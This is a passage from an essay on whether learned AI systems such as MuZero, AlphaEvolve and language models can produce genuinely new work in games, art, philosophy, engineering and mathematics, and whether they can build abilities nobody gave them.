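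$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\big(\text{error in reward}_k + \text{error in outcome}_k + \text{error in choice of move}_k\big).$$

The hidden state in this formula doesn't have to look like a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games from screen images and beat the previous best learning program at 42 of them.

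| Program | Human games | Rules for looking ahead | Go symmetries | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| AlphaGo Zero | Removed | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| AlphaZero | Removed | Built in | Removed | Built in |
| MuZero | Removed | Learned | Removed | Built in |

MuZero's designers also chose its type of network, the format in which it received the board, and the rewards of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The program still received the legal moves for the current board position from the game.

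MuZero is also evidence against Roli and colleagues' claim that a learning system works only with categories it already has. Nobody gave MuZero a category for a threatened king or a captured stone, so it had to form whatever internal distinctions helped it predict. But the set of possible moves and the aim of the game were fixed, so MuZero doesn't show that a program can find a new kind of action, as a person does when they first use an engine block to crack a coconut.

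### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thought the whole history of AI had gone much the same way. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses much more computation overtakes these programs. Deep Blue's win at chess was one of his examples. In the 1970s, speech recognition systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in a competition sponsored by DARPA, a US military research agency. The same happened later in Go and computer vision.

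Part of his explanation is that researchers tend to work as if the amount of available computation were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper. Unlike hand-built knowledge, search and learning can use as much computation as anyone supplies. Hand-built knowledge also often makes a program so complicated that search and learning become harder to apply.

Sutton accepts something close to the objection's second premise. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks people should stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other agents. He concludes that programmers should build in only methods for discovering this complexity. Someone can therefore agree that no fixed list covers human intellectual activity and take this as a reason to write a learner.

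A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still doing the work. His example was networks that label images. People designed these networks to use *convolution*, which means that a network looks for the same pattern in every part of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. The designers did not build in colour constancy, the ability to recognise an object's colour under different lighting, and Brooks thought this was why one network mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Engineers could collect enough labelled pictures to teach the network that stop signs are red, but then people would be putting that knowledge into the labels, which Brooks called "sleight of hand". He added that children learn many things from a handful of examples, and that only very large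 companies could afford to train the biggest networks.

Brooks is right that human ingenuity has moved elsewhere, but some of the work he lists supports the objection more than the rest. Convolution is a single idea that applies to every object in every picture, including objects nobody has invented yet. Labels are more like Cyc's statements, because someone has to supply them for each new category. Language models avoid most labelling, since the next word of a text serves as the label, but developers need human labour again when they want new tasks with rewards. Labelbox, a sponsor of a recent interview with Sutton, offers training environments for AI agents and advertises its "massive network of subject-matter experts".

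### How much should be innate?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who later wrote about Cyc with Lenat, had already made a similar case about DeepMind's programs. DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this against a simple formula:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e).$$

Here $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate representations, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. In a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be close to zero. The no free lunch theorem means that $a$ can't be zero. AlphaGo Zero started with tree search, a representation of the board, the rules, and a procedure for using the board's symmetries. One of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors was a former European Go champion, and ten had worked on AlphaGo.

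Marcus argued that what DeepMind built in was also the wrong sort of thing for general intelligence. People aren't born with the rules of Go, yet someone who has learned the game can play on a board of a different size, or try to lose, without starting again. AlphaZero would probably have needed retraining. He suggested ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, a grasp of causality, a way to weigh costs against benefits, and "a way of representing the affordances of objects". That last item would be a general means of representing an object's uses, not a list of them, which Roli and colleagues say nobody can write for an engine block. When a moderator asked Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, about Marcus's list, he said none of the ten had to be innate.

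MuZero addressed some of Marcus's objections nearly two years later. He had complained that programmers had to supply the rules of each game, and MuZero learned them. He had also expected that one system for both board games and video games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either kind alone. In a sense MuZero did, because its designers added a learned model and allowed for rewards during a game, but neither addition was specific to a particular game.

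Tree search remained after every round of removal, though, which supports Marcus. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man by a standard method without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. It's less clear that his ten items have to be innate. Language models have learned a good deal about causes, objects and their uses from text, with no separate component for any of them, although people disagree about how well they understand these things. Marcus himself called the positive half of his case weaker, because nobody had systematically tested which innate structures help across many kinds of problem.

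He also gave a reason to build in abilities even when a machine could learn them. A baby ibex on a cliff could fall to its death while learning to walk, and a robot might likewise do better if it left the factory already able to walk.

### Who designs the learning algorithm?

People who write a learner need to know how to write a good one. Evolution produced human learning through a long search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues against the idea that engineers would have to run a similar search and accept whatever came out.

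He separates two programs in a system that learns to play Pac-Man. The inner program takes the screen as input and chooses moves. The outer program, the learning algorithm, keeps editing the inner one so that it plays better. In his preferred analogy, the engineers' code corresponds to the genome, training to learning during a lifetime, and the trained player to an adult. Engineers take the place of evolution, much as they did with flight when they studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding machines over many generations.

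Byrnes also gives a rule for dividing the work between programmers and automatic search. Search is best for programs that are too complicated for people to write and that run quickly, since it has to try them millions of times. It suits a program that recognises trucks in pictures but not a learning algorithm, which may take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rests on a few simple principles, such as that things seen before are likely to turn up again and that things are often made of other things. He points to GPT-3, whose learning algorithm people understand, as evidence that such an algorithm can acquire common sense about the world, which Cyc's staff had tried to supply by hand.

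His historical claim was that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that automatic search had at most tuned a few settings. That claim now needs some qualification. *DeepMind built an AI that invents* reports that David Silver of DeepMind has said one of the company's systems discovered a reinforcement learning algorithm better than any people had designed. Still, people designed the learning algorithms behind AlphaZero and GPT-3, which shows that they can write useful learners without repeating evolution.

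Byrnes did not think GPT-3 was necessarily on the path to general intelligence. Training can adjust a model's parameters to reconcile two apparently contradictory facts, and then build on the result. After training, the parameters stay fixed. People keep learning as they think, and he expected a general intelligence to do the same.

### Learning from people or from the world

Sutton disagreed with the many people who took language models for the bitter lesson's greatest success. They did so because a simple method with a vast amount of computation had beaten decades of work on grammar and logic. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, Sutton called the models a way of putting in "lots of human knowledge" and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

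Sutton's main complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result, and changes if the result surprises it. A model that imitates text has no goal beyond predicting the text, so in his view there is no fact about which answer is right. Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards from human judges. If experts mark a cake recipe without tasting the cake, the system can't discover a better recipe that they would underrate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards that depend on what happens, such as whether somebody enjoyed the cake. They argue that a system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have kept doing so without contact with the world.

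This is similar to Roli and colleagues' complaint that programs are limited to the categories people give them. But Silver and Sutton think more experience would solve the problem, while Roli and colleagues think a system would have to be alive to solve it.

Patel replied that developers can use imitation as a starting point, because a model that has learned from text gets some answers right and can then learn from its own attempts. By the time of the interview, language models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is special, because a program can work out the consequences of its assumptions without observing the world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not do harm in principle, but said that in practice it always had, because researchers become attached to it.

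The record is more mixed than that. AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton's view because it improved on AlphaGo by dropping human games. But AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton offer as an early success of learning from experience, began with 100,000 human proofs. AlphaGo Zero also received a clear reward at the end of every game, even when it played badly, whereas an untrained system writing random symbols would almost never produce a proof to be rewarded for. No system has come close to a language model's range without starting from human text. Sutton is trying to change that. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he and Javed, a former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

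Even if he succeeds, people will still have to design the system that sets the learner's reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could set a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network could turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user could then correct the network when the reward was a poor match for the goal. But a program that raised the step count without improving the user's fitness would still be rewarded.

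### A mind that no mathematics can model?

All these disputes assume that some learner could do the job. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, deny it. They accept that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they still hold that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. Their argument, slightly shortened, is:

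1. An artificial general intelligence would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

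Landgrebe and Smith give air turbulence as one of their simpler examples of a complex system. The behaviour of such a system can depend on its distant past, and averaging over many cases loses information about the one at hand. They argue that conversation has these features too, so no collection of conversations is a representative sample from which a network could learn. In their view, learning does not avoid the problem, because a trained network is itself a mathematical model, and so is anything else that runs on a computer. In their second edition of 2025, they keep the core of the argument and also apply it to language models such as ChatGPT.

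Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Some things are impossible with present technology, some would break the laws of physics, and some are impossible for mathematical reasons, such as a program that can always tell whether any other program will eventually stop. Their example of the first kind was controlled nuclear fusion that gives out more energy than it takes in. In December 2022, a laboratory in California got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though much less than the lasers drew from the grid. Landgrebe and Smith say that artificial general intelligence is impossible mainly in the mathematical sense, which no experiment could overturn.

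Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that complex systems are impossible to model mathematically. He distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot" (nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling such systems) from a "Logical Cannot" (there can't be one). Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but their evidence, a long survey of existing methods, supports only the first. To get from the first to the second, they rely on the opinion of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg that no such method will ever be found. Rapaport notes that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith themselves use as an authority, which says that such systems are "algorithmic" and that people can understand them.

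His other main reply is that a machine doesn't need a perfect model. People misunderstand puns, drive into each other and respond badly in emergencies, but they are still intelligent. A self-driving car is worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even if nobody can prove that it will never cause one. A machine also doesn't have to work as a brain does. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system (copying in detail how it works) from simulating it (getting the same results by any method). Most AI researchers want only simulation, so they can reject the argument's second step.

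The history of learning systems gives more reason to reject it. DeepMind beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that AlphaGo worked because Go is a closed game with fixed rules, and because engineers gave the program carefully packaged examples. The first point is fair, but AlphaGo Zero was given no examples and played better, five years before their book came out. Conversation is a better test, since it isn't a closed game. According to Rapaport, they held that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation, and they expected machines to answer urgent cries for help with routine questions and to miss puns. Current language models sometimes make both mistakes, but they usually recognise an emergency and can explain most puns.

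In 2024 Rapaport thought that these models handled language only on the surface and lacked real abilities to remember, reason and plan, and he hoped researchers would combine them with symbolic AI. But nobody had shown that a computer couldn't have those abilities. Turing showed that a program that solved the halting problem would lead to a contradiction, so no such program can exist. Rapaport finds no proof of that kind in Landgrebe and Smith's book.

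## How well do learned systems do art, philosophy and technology?

Nobody has proved that a computer can't paint, philosophise or invent, so the best evidence is what learned systems produce. A work in these fields can be new in different ways. Most new works are new results by a standard that people already accept, such as a proof of an open problem or a good story of a familiar kind. Occasionally someone starts a new style, as the Impressionists did with their loose dabs of colour, or changes the standard itself, as Descartes tried to do for philosophical argument. A system could do one of these without the others, and nearly all the studies test only for new results.

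### Writing like a Nobel laureate

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers trained in American master's programmes in creative writing. Each wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, some of them Nobel laureates. Readers then judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

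In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges compare passages by humans and AI models. When the models had only a prompt, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons. The researchers then fine-tuned a model for each author by training it further on that author's complete works, and the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of comparisons. The lay judges preferred the AI both times. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages from prompting, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

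These results are evidence that a machine can write prose that experts admire. But a 450-word passage doesn't need a plot, and the human writers had to imitate someone else, which most of them hadn't trained to do. The contest also didn't test whether the models could invent a new style, because the style was part of the assignment. The fine-tuned models imitated novelists roughly as Cope's program imitated Bach, and they likewise needed the author's works to do it.

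The results for poetry are similar, at least with ordinary readers. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style. People guessed the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, including rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suspected that non-experts liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. Also in 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to sort 50 images into human and AI work. About 11,000 took part, and the typical score was 60%. He had avoided AI images with obvious giveaways, so the result applies to selected AI images rather than typical ones.

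Readers might still rate a story lower if they know a machine wrote it. In *Know Your Author* (2026), researchers gave about 250 people a short story with a human label, an AI label or no label. Average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and these differences could easily be chance. But a study of this size could well have missed a penalty of a third of a point.

### Time is a river

All these tests assess one work at a time. A system could win every comparison by writing much the same good story each time, and there is evidence that language models tend to do this. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. The models came from different companies, so one developer's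 training doesn't explain the similarity.

Using the models can also make people's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another.

Better prompts may fix part of this. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compared AI fiction with human fiction in the same genres, using a numerical measure of text similarity, and found that the AI texts were less alike than the human ones. The most varied group imitated prize-nominated fiction, for which the researchers had written elaborate prompts, each with a different biography. So a model can produce variety when somebody supplies different starting points, whereas human authors get theirs from their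 own lives. The result would be stronger if a model had also invented the biographies and the stories had stayed just as varied.

*StoryScope* (2026) removed the surface style from human and AI fiction and could still tell the two apart by their narrative choices. In a sense, language models do have a style of their own. They are known for overusing dashes and words like "delve" and "tapestry", and apparently they also plot in a characteristic way. But a new style in art is usually one that other artists want to adopt, and developers have been trying to get rid of this one.

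### Advice from a philosopher and from GPT-4o

Most studies of AI and philosophy are about moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked 900 Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the New York Times. People rated the language model GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In a companion study with 501 people, an earlier GPT model's justifications of moral judgements also did better than those of a representative sample of Americans.

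The word "perceived" in the title matters because dilemmas like these have no agreed answers to check advice against. People may rate advice as correct because it is clear, tactful or close to what they already thought. Appiah also writes for a newspaper, so his column has to entertain as well as advise. The study shows that a model can give moral advice that the public respects. Other philosophers would have to judge whether the reasoning was any good, and they might disagree with each other.

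An earlier test did include specialists. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had people pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well short of the 80% the researchers had expected, and ordinary participants did about as well as chance. GPT-3 is weak by present standards. But this test, like the fiction contest, measured imitation, and the views in the model's answers were Dennett's.

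As of late 2026, there is little evidence about how well AI systems write original philosophy. Specialists could judge new papers by AI systems and by their colleagues without knowing which were which, but sizable tests of this kind are hard to find. Such a test could show whether a system can make a good new argument by current standards, but not whether it can change how philosophers argue, since referees apply those standards.

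### How AlphaEvolve invents

Many inventions are easier to judge than arguments, because somebody can try them out. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, relies on this. Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any version of the first.
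2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from its database and puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, often with quick tests first so that hopeless versions don't waste time.
5. The database keeps the versions with high scores, along with some that work differently from the leaders, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that pays off later. The loop then returns to step 2.

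One of its inventions decides where jobs run in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor time and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job fits, and the idle processors go to waste. Google's scheduling software gives every suitable machine a score and prefers the machine with the highest. AlphaEvolve found this formula for the score:

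$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula penalises machines on which the job would use a much larger share of one resource than of the other.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so $c$ and $m$ are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 5 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so $c$ is 0.8, $m$ is 0.2 and the score is −5.25. The job goes to the first machine. Placing it on the second would have left one processor free, with 32 gigabytes of memory that few other jobs could use.

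The evaluator for this task was a simulation of Google's data centres, based on records of past jobs. AlphaEvolve's formula beat the one already in use, including on recent records that AlphaEvolve had not used. Google then adopted the formula in all its data centres, where it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, a large amount at Google's scale.

Samuel wanted his checkers program to generate its own terms but knew of no satisfactory way to do it. AlphaEvolve did something close to this, although it started from an existing formula and four quantities chosen by engineers. Google's engineers can read the result and see why it works, which is one reason they preferred it to a neural network. The result would therefore fail the Lovelace test, even though no engineer thought of it.

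People, not AlphaEvolve, noticed that computing capacity was going to waste, decided what would count as a solution and wrote the evaluator. The division of labor was the same when Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The method works wherever somebody can write a program that scores the results, which is possible for much of engineering, but nobody knows how to write one that scores how good a novel is.

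### From a doctoral chapter to the Riemann hypothesis

A computer can also check a proof if somebody writes it in a language like Lean, which makes every step explicit. Most of the mathematical results of 2026 came from general language models, and these results became much more ambitious as the year went on.

In May the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open problems about sets of whole numbers and their sums (The Decoder, *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*). On the first problem, the best known construction used numbers that grew exponentially. In 17 minutes the model found one where they grew only as a square, by replacing part of the old proof with a tool that specialists knew but had not thought of using there. ($2^{50}$ is about a quadrillion, while $50^2$ is 2,500.) A more general problem took it just under an hour. Isaac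 Rajagopal, the student whose result it had improved, called its first step routine but said its key idea was "completely original" as far as he could tell. Gowers thought the work would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis.

Other results that spring and summer were counterexamples. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports two of them. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another.

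In August, just after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models could prove difficult statements, so their strength wasn't mainly in searching for exceptions. He didn't think they were better than people at every part of mathematics, because they are so fast that they would then have produced far more results. Many more results soon followed. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, in The Straits Times, reports that this took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents working in parallel. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 350 further results. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, quotes a department chair who said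 that one of them would instantly earn a human author a Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize. Some of the other papers later needed correction or withdrawal.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem of all. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. What it means for prime numbers is easier to state. A standard formula, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates how many primes there are up to $x$. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is always less than

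$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

once $x$ is above a few thousand. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula can be wrong by at most 1.1 million.

In August, by Anthropic's account, Claude tried to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but found a different result about the zeta function. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean's main library explained in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) why they had full confidence in the proof. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the library's statement, not an easier one with the same name. Several independent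 checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

Alpöge guided Claude in producing the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have needed the guiding person's expertise, though Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Do they only recombine what people made?

A common objection is that learned systems only rearrange human work. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in May that these systems were still "mostly rehashing" techniques from the literature. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts the systems' results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

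One of OpenAI's ten results from the summer settled a long-standing question about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, recalls reading the draft and finding that a crucial step rested on his work with Gábor Kun. He was astonished and relieved. He had always hoped their theory would have an important application but had never found the right setting for it.

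Thom's case shows why "only" is the wrong word for recombination. The pieces were available, and one of the people who had made them had been looking for a use for them, yet it took a machine to find the combination. There are about 450 million ways to choose two papers from 30,000 and 4.5 trillion ways to choose three, and nearly all of these combinations produce nothing useful. Picking a good one is a large part of what people mean by originality in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. The second of those is a recombination, and Tao clearly didn't think it would be easy.

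The complaint that these systems start from human work also applies to people, since Thom and Kun built on other mathematicians too. A stronger complaint is that a learned system never adds a new concept and only combines those it was given. Roli and colleagues similarly compare a program's world to a box of Lego. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of a calculator, which could not have subtracted three from two before somebody developed the idea of negative numbers. Mathematicians call developing such concepts theory building.

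It is not yet clear whether Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains new ideas. The mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and said people had toyed with them but not managed to put them together. At first glance, he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of their proof was a deep conceptual advance and how much was existing technique.

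Zador, the neuroscientist who compared the genome with the brain's wiring, has tried to measure the proof's breadth. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields, both the highest of the five. He adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. That would fit Tao's second possibility. But Zador says he is not a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically from the names of files and results. The original code also contained much that the proof didn't need, which may have inflated its measured breadth.

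In mathematics, nobody has yet refuted the claim about concepts, but nobody has shown it to be true either. The way people have described the earlier results gives it some support, while the distinctions that MuZero formed for itself count slightly against it.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing for the fluid equations. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. If Buckmaster is right, the model deserves less credit for that result, but we would learn little about what such models can do in general.

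### Solved but not understood

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), published on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new insight, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI system can deliver the answer without any of this, and the medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could do mathematics more harm than good.

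The Riemann proof came ten weeks later and is a good example of what they meant. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify it, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what the proof was. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a team at Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, with help from several AI models, has written a 265-page account of the ideas, though it still has gaps. Machines are therefore doing some of the explaining as well, but nobody can yet say they have produced the understanding the medallists want.

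Not every medallist agreed with the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers argues that mathematicians lie on a spectrum from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding to solve problems. He counts himself in the second group and didn't want to tell them that their attitude was wrong. He also had a more personal reason to be unhappy about AI's success. His group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models managed it without any of the group's insights, and he says the group has had to accept Sutton's bitter lesson.

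Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that mathematicians have changed their standards for understanding, and even for valid proof, before. They moved from geometric constructions to symbols, and later accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects AI to bring another such change. He may be right, but in his examples people decided to accept the new kind of proof, and a system that sets off a debate about standards hasn't necessarily proposed a new one itself.

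The evidence for new results is therefore overwhelming in mathematics, good in at least some kinds of engineering, and fair in short fiction. There is much less evidence for new styles, and the best of it comes from Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. After AlphaGo, the professionals played better and tried new moves more often. They took up some openings that teachers had long warned against, such as invading a corner very early in the game. This is a real change of style that began with machines. But Go players can judge a new style by whether it wins games, a test that painting lacks.

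There is hardly any evidence that learned systems can create new standards. The closest case may be Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, in which some writers lost confidence in their own taste and began to question what good writing is after learning that they had preferred AI passages to human ones. The models met the writers' existing standard but did not offer a new one.

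## Can a system build abilities that nobody gave it?

Learned systems have abilities that nobody wrote into them, but people still choose their training data, their tasks and how the results are scored. If these choices limit what a system can learn, people will have to supply something new for each new kind of ability, and a milder form of the objection still applies. The alternative is *bootstrapping*, in which a small initial system uses its abilities to build new ones that nobody gave it. Many researchers have doubted that this can continue for more than a few steps. Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann both suggested that it may depend on whether the system starts above some threshold.

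### Ideas in an atomic pile

Near the end of his 1950 paper, Turing returned to Lovelace's remark and considered whether a person can only inject an idea into a machine, which responds for a while and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, each neutron leads on average to more than one other, and the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

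The arithmetic is simple. If each idea prompts $k$ new ones on average, then one idea leads to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{for } k < 1.$$

That makes ten ideas if $k$ is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. If $k$ is 1.1, the total has no limit, and the fiftieth round alone adds about 117 ideas. Near the threshold, a small difference in $k$ between two minds can make an enormous difference to how many ideas they produce.

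Turing thought that most human minds are below the threshold, a smallish proportion are above it, and animals are very definitely below it. He asked whether anyone could make a machine above it, but he had no evidence that they could, and he described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not as a convincing argument. The comparison also ignores the quality of the ideas, since a machine that endlessly prompts itself to produce bad ones is above the threshold too.

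### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann used a different argument to conclude that there is a threshold of complexity, below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. It seems that a machine must be more complex than anything it builds, because it has to contain a plan of the product as well as the tools for carrying out the plan. But living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and over many generations evolution has produced far more complex ones.

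His design, in the posthumous book by von Neumann (1966), *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, works roughly like this:

1. A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives on a tape.
2. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine.

If this machine has a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, it will build a complete copy of itself. It uses the tape once as instructions and once as something to copy, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on for ever. Cells use DNA in the same two ways. The tape can also describe a device that does some other job. If a chance error changes that part of the tape, the machine's descendants inherit a different device and can still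 reproduce.

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* reports that von Neumann wanted to know how complex something must be before it can evolve by natural selection, and that in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois he called self-replication trivial, since even crystals do it. *From Idea to Reality* describes his machines as able to evolve into more complex ones that do arbitrary tasks as well as reproduce. A later mathematical treatment, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proves that in most cases the ability to produce descendants declines irreversibly from parent to offspring, but that there is a threshold.

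Von Neumann's scheme refutes the idea that a maker must always be more complex than its product. It doesn't show that improvement will be fast, because its improvements come from random errors and selection.

### How AM found the prime numbers

Researchers had been trying since the 1950s to write programs with a general ability to learn. In Hall's view, AM and EURISKO, two programs that Lenat wrote before Cyc, came closest. AM, which appeared in 1976, began with elementary concepts about sets and lists, and with 243 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics created new concepts from old ones, and others rated how interesting the results were. AM kept a list of possible tasks, worked on the one with the best reasons behind it, and added any new tasks that work suggested.

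Its best-known run went from lists to a famous conjecture. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains the main steps:

1. AM had a test for whether two lists are equal, and it loosened this into a test for whether they are the same size.
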